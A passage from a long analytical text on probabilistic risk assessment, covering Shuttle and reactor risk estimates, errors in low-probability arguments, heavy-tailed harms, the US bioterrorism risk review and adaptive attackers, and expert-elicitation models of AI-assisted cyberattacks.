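The Shuttle's accident record makes it easier to tell which risk estimates were wrong, because the estimates were further apart. After the orbiter Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman remarked that the lowest figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

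NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia:

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 1.35 | 39% |
| **1 in 100,000** | 0.00135 | about one in a million |

The record fits the engineers' figure but not the managers'. The managers could not have got theirs from experience, because the 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last, all without a loss, ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent.

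Probabilistic risk assessment should not be blamed for the one in 100,000 figure, because NASA made little use of the method at the time. An assessment NASA received in 1995 put the risk at about one in 130, within a factor of two of the final record. NASA later applied the method to the earliest flights and concluded that their risk had been roughly one in ten. The average over 135 flights therefore hides a large improvement and does not measure the risk of any particular flight.

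### Weak points behind the totals

Defenders of these analyses say they are more useful for identifying what contributes to the risk than for estimating its total. Before 1975, American regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The year before the accident, a review group had criticised the study for greatly understating its uncertainty but recommended wider use of its methods, and both judgements look right in hindsight.

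The Space Shuttle is a similar case. In 1990, the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the orbiter's thousands of heat-protection tiles. They found that 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk from tile failure, and warned that insulation breaking off the fuel tank could hit the tiles. Thirteen years later, a piece of that insulation fatally damaged Columbia. The analysts had identified the hazard but had not predicted the exact accident, because the insulation struck the carbon panels at the front of the wing rather than the tiles.

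To decide which tiles to inspect first, NASA only needed to know that some mattered far more than others. If every probability in the analysis were ten times too low, the order would be the same. Such an error matters more when someone uses the total risk to decide whether to launch.

### Errors in the argument

A very low estimate has another problem, which more careful arithmetic cannot remove. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

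P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the published estimate, multiplied by the chance that the argument is right. The second is the risk that remains if the argument is wrong. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe:

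(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

A reasonable estimate of the risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often scientific work is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, if all biomedical journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted. Physicists make mistakes too. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses claiming a sufficiently low accident probability are "so often wrong", and stresses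 that human wickedness is not the cause.

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about its argument nearly always raises the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. With an estimate of 10 per cent, a flawed argument may overstate the risk as easily as understate it.

A safety study for a particle collider in New York shows how this happens. Some people feared that the machine might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists calculated a chance of less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the chance of disaster they calculated.

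Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for the collider after it had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only ever observe a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, but the earlier checks had missed the flaw.

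Ord and colleagues prefer to rely on several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are wrong. When critics worried that a larger collider in Geneva might produce black holes, physicists first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. One that didn't evaporate would be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which is also unlikely. If both arguments fail, the survival of very dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays suggests that a black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

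An AI developer can build a safety case from more than one argument, for example that a model cannot help with a weapon and that its filters would block such help anyway. The arguments have to be independent, however. If the developer chose the filters based on tests that underestimated the model's abilities, the same mistake could undermine both arguments.

### Harm with no stable average

Even a sound argument may not yield a useful expected harm if the harms are *heavy-tailed*. This means that the rare largest events make up much or most of the total. Take an invented technology with these accidents:

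- 10 or more deaths: once in 10 years
- 100 or more deaths: once in 100 years
- 1,000 or more deaths: once in 1,000 years, and so on

Accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people cause about 2.3 deaths a year on average. Those that kill between 100 and 1,000 are ten times rarer and ten times worse, so they add another 2.3. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. In reality no accident can kill more than the world's population, but the average then depends on how far the pattern continues, which can't be determined from records of smaller accidents. Over any 50 years, there is a 61 per cent chance that no accident kills 100 or more people, and an analyst who averaged the deaths in such a record would miss most of the risk.

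Mathematicians often describe such harms with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size *x* falls in proportion to

x^(−α)

The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, as in the example, where α is 1. If α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so an average calculated from records can jump each time a new largest event occurs. In 2020, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined 72 major epidemics and found tails so heavy that past averages were no guide to future deaths. This matters for any AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

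A *frequency-consequence curve*, which is Kaplan and Garrick's curve with annual frequencies on one axis and usually deaths on the other, avoids the average. A regulator can use it to set a limit for every size of accident. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites allows an accident that kills at least *N* people no more often than

0.001 / N² per year

The limit is once in 100,000 years for accidents with 10 deaths and once in 10 million years for accidents with 100. Because accidents ten times as large must be a hundred times rarer, each tenfold increase in deaths adds a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before, and the total stays finite.

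Limits of this kind are common in other industries. Koessler and colleagues found that these industries more often define a risk threshold with several pairs of likelihood and severity than with a single pair. Britain's safety regulator has also used a single point on the curve, treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 per year. California's AI law uses almost the same number of deaths but sets no frequency.

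A curve makes it harder to overlook the risk of a catastrophe when the average is small, but the data needed to estimate that risk are still missing. On the Dutch line, the limit for 1,000 deaths is one in a billion per year. Accident records could not confirm such a low figure, and Ord's formula gives good reason to doubt a calculation that produced it.

### Catastrophes with no record

General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If we treat those years like the hours of a test, the absence of an AI catastrophe rules out only rates above about three catastrophes every four years. Even that limit assumes the danger has stayed the same, but the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

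Developers can learn much more about ordinary failures, because a model may answer millions of questions a day. If it gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 answers, a large sample will reveal the problem, provided someone recognises the bad answers. Even a count of a model's visible actions can be too low, as when Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests missed one of the four intrusions.

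Smaller incidents also offer a partial check on estimates of larger ones, as Ord and colleagues suggest. Suppose a risk model predicts 20 minor AI-assisted attacks on hospitals a year and one disastrous attack a century. If hospitals report 200 minor attacks in a year, the model is wrong and its figure for disasters deserves little trust. A correct prediction of the minor ones would be encouraging, but the disaster might depend on something that never happens in minor attacks, such as an attack that spreads from one hospital to every other.

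*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares decisions about AI with the decision to launch Challenger. NASA had no large statistical trials to consult either, so its engineers had to argue from what they knew of the rocket. In such cases, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, because going ahead and holding back both carry a risk. The argument is fair, but the engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, and AI assessors have no comparable evidence.

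The usual objection to counting tiny, unproven probabilities is that a sufficiently frightening story could then be used to forbid anything. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies more directly that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This matters for model error because a hidden flaw in an estimate of one in a billion almost certainly means that the risk is higher, whereas a flaw in an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent could just as well mean that the experts are too worried. No accident record can yet show whether such an estimate is too high or too low.

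## Lessons from terrorism risk assessment about attackers who adapt

Engineers who estimate how often accidents will happen assume that their estimate will not change the frequency, and that a safeguard against one accident will not make another more likely. Reinforcing one pipe in a reactor, for example, does not make the next pipe more likely to burst. A deliberate attacker can violate both assumptions. Risk analysts argued about this for years after the US government tried to rate bioterrorism by probability and consequence.

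### The hurried worker and the attacker

A worker who passes through a robot's gate forty times a shift may tape down the switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. The designer can deal with this kind of foreseeable misuse because the worker plainly wants to save time, and a gate that opens quickly removes most of the temptation. If he can't defeat the switch, he will put up with it rather than look for another hazard, because he isn't trying to cause an injury.

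An attacker wants the harm itself, or something that depends on it, such as a ransom. A stronger lock on the door doesn't remove that motive, so the attacker may try the window or the house next door. How often attackers try the window therefore depends partly on how strong the door lock is.

### How the US government rated bioterrorism

In 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006, covering 28 disease agents. At DHS's request, the National Research Council (2008), an advisory body of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment.

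DHS took its method from nuclear safety. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, explains that the analysts divided an attack into 17 stages. The first three covered how often a group would try, what kind of target it would choose and which agent it would use. Later stages included opportunities to stop or detect the attack. Experts estimated the probability of each possible outcome at each stage, and a single agent could require more than 5,000 estimates.

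For each scenario, or path through the stages, the analysts multiplied the combined probability by the expected deaths. Once terrorists had chosen an agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and could kill tens of thousands of people. With 50,000 deaths, it would contribute

0.0000000001 × 50,000 = 0.000005 expected deaths.

The analysts then added up the scenarios for each agent, of which the largest tree had 192,928, and ranked the agents by the totals.

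### What the reviewers objected to

In this tree, a terrorist's choice of target was a random event, like a valve sticking. The committee objected that DHS had used the probability of each choice as an input, when the analysis should have produced it. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the expected deaths in the model would rise, but the probability of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same. Fixed probabilities also made no sense for terrorists, who could watch what the United States did and react.

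In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argue that before 11 September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and using planes. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than it seems, because almost any event looks improbable if an analyst describes it exactly enough in advance, and DHS did add its scenarios together. The better point is that al-Qaeda picked a target and weapon that would work against the defences it saw, rather than picking at random.

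Some other faults had little to do with terrorists. DHS reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total. If three agents had expected deaths of 600, 300 and 100, readers would see 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The committee imagined a cheap alarm that helped cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. The three figures would fall to 200, 100 and 33, but the published shares would stay the same, so nobody could have used them to decide whether the alarm was worth buying.

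The committee also found an error in the formula for repeated attacks. After one success, if each further attack has a chance λ of succeeding and the first failure ends the series, the expected number of successful attacks is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

For λ = 0.9, this gives 10 attacks. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and its later replacement gave 91. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) conceded only one mistake in the assessment and said the mistake had not affected the results.

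The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. It called for an independent panel to oversee the work and for models that represent terrorists as intelligent opponents. In its public response, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

DHS also used a shorter formula to set priorities for protecting things like power grids and ports:

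risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Threat* is the probability of an attack, *vulnerability* the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and *consequence* the loss if it does. Together, these give expected harm, with the probability split in two. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a common method for rating cyber risk, uses similar components. Jackson and colleagues note that such cyber methods assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

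Tony Cox, who had analysed risk matrices and sat on the review committee, criticised the formula the same year. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), he argues that the formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. One reason is that it leaves out correlations between its three terms, which can reverse a ranking.

An invented warehouse shows how. Half the time it is full, with its doors open for lorries, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and a successful attack would cost 100. The rest of the time it is locked and empty, with a vulnerability of 0.2 and nothing to lose. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 50 = 25. An office with a constant vulnerability of 0.6 and a loss of 50 scores 30, so it seems the larger risk. But the warehouse's true average is

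(0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) / 2 = 40.

That still assumes the attacker arrives at random. An attacker who watches the warehouse will come when it is full, and the expected loss is then 80.

### Hardening one of two targets

The same problem affects decisions about what to protect. Take two targets, A and B, each of which would lose 100 in a successful attack. A has a vulnerability of 0.8 and B of 0.5, and 90 per cent of past attacks hit A. For each attack, the formula gives a risk of

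0.9 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 77.

If the defender hardens A until its vulnerability is 0.2, the computed risk drops to

0.9 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 23.

The 90 per cent figure dates from when A was the easier target. An attacker who picks the better target could expect to cause a loss of 80 at A before the hardening, and can expect to cause 50 at B after it. The hardening still helps, but it lowers the expected loss by 30 instead of 54.

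Real attackers may not all switch. Some may have a grudge against A or not know about the new defences. If a share *s* of them still attack A, the expected loss is

20s + 50(1 − s)

This equals 23 only if *s* stays at 0.9. Records from before the hardening can't show what *s* will be afterwards.

The formula can also favour the wrong purchase. Suppose the defender could spread the same effort over both targets and bring each down to 0.35:

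| | Formula, with 90% of attacks on A | Attacker picks the better target |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 77 | 80 |
| **Harden A only** | 23 | 50 |
| **Harden both** | 35 | 35 |

A defender who trusts the formula will put everything into protecting A, while one who expects attackers to adapt will protect both. In this example, the second defender doesn't need to know what share of attackers will choose each one.

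### What the attacker may know

Better experts would not necessarily solve the problem. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which the experts' probabilities are correct and secret, and the defender still chooses badly. The attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would save 900,000 of those lives if that plan succeeded, or lightly for both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan succeeded.

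B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender prepares for B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will. Otherwise, the attacker turns to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

- Heavy defence against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Light defence against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender knew the right odds for each plan and still prepared for the wrong attack, because the attacker was going to learn something before choosing. Reactor failures don't involve this kind of learning.

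Past success rates can mislead too. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender sees only the totals, while the attackers know which of their people carried out each attack:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **All attackers** | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| **Elite attackers** | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| **Ordinary attackers** | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

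Both groups succeed more often with type B, but a defender who saw only the first row would conclude that type A is the main weakness, because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If better defences against type A push everyone towards type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The 91 per cent comes from just 11 attacks, so a careful analyst would not rely on it, but someone who saw only the totals would have no reason to investigate. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it saw a certain misuse fail repeatedly and did not know that only beginners had tried it.

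If risk estimates leak, they can change the attacks they were meant to predict. An attacker who sees the defender's ranking may avoid the top entries, expecting the defender to be prepared for them. Another attacker, unsure what will work, may copy the top entry and make the prediction come true. The National Academies' *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* lists terrorists among the parties with an interest in the assessment because they would like to discover it. AI companies face a milder version of this problem when they publish how well their safeguards performed.

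### The case for expert probabilities

DHS replied that its experts had considered that terrorists are intelligent. Intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions before estimating probabilities, and one committee member had defended this approach at a meeting. DHS added that a simpler analysis run alongside the main one had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities. The committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report.

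Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods more fully in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They considered expected loss a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, for terrorists as much as for earthquakes. In a later exchange, Ezell added that Brown and Cox's small examples did not show that their methods would work on a real problem.

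Ezell and colleagues are right that someone can state a degree of belief about anything, including an enemy's next move, and Kaplan and Garrick's idea of probability allows this. But when the defender acts on that probability, the action can change what the enemy does. To account for this, analysts need a probability for each defence they might choose, such as a 90 per cent chance of an attack at A if they do nothing and a 20 per cent chance if they harden A. Experts could supply these figures, but they would have to make many more judgements, with few attacks to check them against.

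Brown and Cox went further in their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), arguing that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attacker has, however hard they try to think like one. They also cite the evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises. Simple models that relied heavily on the recent past came close to the system's target of 80 per cent accuracy. But a model that only projects the past forward will miss all new conflicts, which are what its users most need to know about.

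Both sides had ties to the work they were judging. Brown and Cox had served on the review committee, whose chair, Gregory Parnell, had proposed one of its alternative models. Ezell's co-authors included Steve Bennett, who managed the assessment for DHS.

### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three alternatives. Parnell's keeps the event tree and its probabilities for chance events. At the stages where terrorists decide, however, the model selects the option with the greatest expected damage instead of assigning a probability to each option.

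The second model has three steps. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in stock. A vaccine helps in the third step only if someone bought it in the first. Leaving out the last step, the defender looks for the defence *d* that gives

min over *d* of [ max over attacks *a* of damage(*d*, *a*) ]

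In the table for targets A and B, this means taking the lowest number in the right-hand column, 35. The third model simulates a similar game many times with randomly varied damage and counts how often each choice is best, so that the defender does not overlook an attack that is almost as bad as the worst.

These models require information about which attacks are possible, how much damage each would do under each defence, what resources the attacker has and what the attacker wants, but not the probability that the attacker prefers one attack to another. The committee assumed that terrorists want to maximise the harm that the defender wants to minimise, and cited an al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. If terrorists want something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts.

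DHS objected that this amounts to planning for the worst case. Terrorists don't know which of their options would do the most damage, and even the US government, after years of modelling, can't always predict the effects of an attack. DHS argued that the models would need data on how terrorists perceive the consequences, and that no such data exist. The criticism is fair because a defender could waste money guarding against an attack that no terrorist would think of. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains that a later approach, adversarial risk analysis, drops the assumption that both sides know the same things. But the analyst must then estimate what the attacker believes, which is another expert judgement.

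The models also do not estimate how often terrorists will attack, because the committee told DHS to drop that stage. They estimate how much damage to expect if someone does attack, which is enough to compare two defences but not to calculate a risk per year. Guide 51's definition of risk requires the probability of harm, and these models supply only part of it.

### Attackers who can change models

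The list of possible attacks is the hardest part for a developer of general-purpose AI to supply, for the same reasons that the AI's hazards are hard to list. Red teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to win, can find some of these attacks. The committee contrasted it with TOPOFF 3, a large government exercise in which defenders responded to attacks that the organisers had scripted. Testing a chatbot's filters with a fixed set of harmful requests is also a scripted exercise. The developer would learn more from testers who can see what the filters block and try again. The committee added that red teaming reveals weaknesses but does not by itself show which defence is worth the money.

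Attackers can also go to another company. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 first flew from Malta, on an airline with minimal security. Staff in Frankfurt and London did not inspect the bag because they assumed someone in Malta already had. Similarly, if one chatbot refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can try a competitor's, or download an open model and run it without a filter. The first company would see misuse of its product fall and might record a lower risk, even though the number of victims stayed the same.

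### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Buying resold access avoids a developer's checks on its customers, so it looks like adaptation, though some buyers may have only wanted a lower price.

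The Centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. Persistence alone can make an estimate of vulnerability too low. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred, even though the defences are the same. The Centre also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so organisations can reduce the risk without first working out how much of it comes from AI.

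According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

The count cannot show how many. It depends on three things at once:

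reports = attempts × chance of success × share of breaches reported

AI could have raised the first two, but one newly discovered flaw in a widely used program could also produce hundreds of reports in two weeks, and publicity about hacking could lead more companies to look for breaches and report them. Victims usually see what an intruder did but not which tools the intruder used. Even proof that an attacker used an AI model would not show whether the attack would have failed without it. Quantified models of AI-assisted cyberattacks are meant to estimate how much difference AI makes, and a raw count of breaches provides little evidence of that.

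The rise shows how quickly a frequency can go out of date, but it also doesn't show that attackers were responding to anyone's safeguards. Whatever the cause, an assessor who had taken the spring figure as the annual rate would have been wrong by a factor of about eight by October. To find out how much of the rise was due to AI, the regulator could investigate a random sample of breaches from both periods and ask AI developers to check their records for the same attacks. However, attackers who ran open models on their own computers would have left no such records.

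## Models of AI misuse built on expert judgement

A count of breaches can't show how many would have happened without AI. Some researchers therefore divide an attack into parts and have specialists judge how much AI changes each part. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from people who know a field. The method estimates both elements of risk in Guide 51, the probability of harm and its severity, although many of its inputs are opinions.

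In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the most developed version of this approach. They want developers and regulators to be able to claim, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, the yearly damage will very probably exceed $1 billion. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

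### A ransomware gang and a small company

The method has six steps, starting with the choice of scenarios. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possible scenarios for cyberattacks alone. They drop unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour attacks that have often happened before. The nine scenarios in the cyber study range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a state stealing weapons designs.

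One of the nine models covers a gang of about ten people with about $1 million to spend. The gang breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. It hopes for about $100,000 on average.

In the second step, the researchers split the risk into four factors:

yearly harm = number of gangs × attacks per gang per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

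Some invented figures show how modest changes add up:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of gangs** | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| **Attacks per gang per year** | 40 | 60 | × 1.5 |
| **Chance of success** | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| **Damage per successful attack** | $250,000 | $300,000 | × 1.2 |
| **Yearly harm** | $50 million | $173 million | × 3.5 |

The researchers divide the attack into stages from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into the network and moving around inside it. They assume that the gang must succeed at every stage, so the chance of a successful attack is itself a product of the chances for each stage. If there are six stages and each works 70 per cent of the time, 12 per cent of attacks succeed. If AI raises each stage's success rate to 80 per cent, 26 per cent succeed.

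Real attacks can partly succeed, as when a gang steals only some of the data. Dividing an attack into more stages makes each stage easier to judge, but the experts may then have different attacks in mind, and the product of their estimates may not correspond to any attack that a gang would carry out.

The third step is to estimate a baseline for every factor, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. Most of the evidence comes from reports by police, government agencies and security companies over the previous two or three years, before criminals used AI widely. Attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet, so data on success rates are scarce. A specialist therefore reviews each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested this check by falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is good evidence that he was paying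 attention, but a reviewer who sees a finished figure may still accept one that is moderately wrong.

The fourth step links the factors to something a developer can measure. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 flaws from real software. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and pick a few to represent different levels of ability.

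In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for an AI that can reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 sets of estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates alone, discussed them online and then revised them. One such model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

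The last step combines the experts' answers by simulation. The researchers fit a curve to each expert's range for each factor. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the yearly harm. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

### What the nine models estimate

With the best AI of October 2025, seven of the nine models give a higher expected loss than the baseline, and the increase is largest for amateur phishing. The estimates rise significantly further with an AI that can solve every task in the benchmarks. No factor is consistently the main cause of the increases across the nine models, and AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can say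 where they disagree.

The human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The two exceptions, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, show how the form of an estimate can affect the result. In both, the expected loss fell when attackers had the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts' reasons were partly about hacking, since they thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the study uses a curve whose average is

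(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values are the ends of the curve. Suppose the baseline is 20 attacks a year, with a range from 10 to 150. The average is 40. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 22 but gives a range of only 15 to 30, the average falls to about 22. The model then shows AI reducing the number of attacks, although the expert thought the most likely number would go up.

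On the ransomware model, where both groups made estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. They agreed much less on quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps multiply. If three quantities were each 70 per cent lower, the total would be

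0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or less than 3 per cent of the human figure. In the actual study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones.

Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes little sense if that AI can do everything the weaker one can. But one human expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, possibly because the five simulated roles were too similar.

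The human experts' uncertainty grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Their average for total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, because a small number of very high results accounted for much of the expected harm.

These wide ranges describe the experts' uncertainty about the average damage, not how much the damage varies from one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates the total when harms are heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling extreme cases separately. The study also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack. Other simplifications raise the estimates, because the researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI despite any safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response.

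### Bands instead of figures

Wisakanto and colleagues consider precise probabilities unrealistic for events with little or no history. Once assessors have traced a path from a model's abilities to a harm, they place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues quote the formula for the likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

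Suppose an assessor gives a path to a major water-supply failure the values 0.5, 0.06 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0003, which falls in a band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the last value should have been 0.03, the product would be 0.0009, which is in the same band. A smaller error could move a product that starts near the edge of a band into the next one.

A matrix then combines the likelihood band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to give one of ten risk levels. This avoids a serious fault in ISO's matrix for machinery, which puts one death and a million deaths in the same top class. The broad likelihood bands also make clear that the estimates are rough.

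The formula is less helpful for representing how many people might misuse a model. It uses a single probability of misuse whether one person tries once or a hundred groups try every week, whereas the ransomware model has separate factors for the number of attackers and the number of attempts. Assessors would also have to state the time period that the probability covers, which machinery assessors often left out without noticing.

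A report card brings together the risk levels for all the paths. Assessors also record their evidence, assumptions and reasons, so a regulator who doubts the 0.06 can find out where it came from. This record is probably the most useful part of the method, since the figure may be little better than a guess.

### Networks that track a threshold

Most companies' thresholds for cyber risk contain no numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found a few exceptions. Magic, an AI developer, sets its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding previously unknown software flaws. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later removed it. Most other thresholds use vague words and treat a model as either risky or safe.

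Jackson and colleagues propose replacing this line with a probability from a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain facts, such as how good AI-written phishing messages are, and whose arrows show which facts influence which. The final node represents the overall risk, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable".

Take an invented network with only two nodes. Experts see a 30 per cent chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as a human specialist. If it does, they think there is a 40 per cent chance that the overall risk is intolerable, and otherwise 5 per cent. Before any testing, the chance of an intolerable risk is

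0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155, or about 16 per cent.

The model then passes a test that a specialist-level model would pass 90 per cent of the time and a weaker one 20 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model is at specialist level is now

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

and the chance of an intolerable risk rises to about 28 per cent. The calculation also works backwards. An analyst can assume that the risk is intolerable and see which facts would most likely be behind it, or change one node at a time to find out which defence would help most.

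Opinions and data can go into the same node. An expert might expect 20 per cent of people to click on a fraudulent link and be confident enough for this opinion to count as ten observations. If 12 of 30 people click in a trial, the combined estimate is

(2 + 12) / (10 + 30) = 0.35, or 35 per cent.

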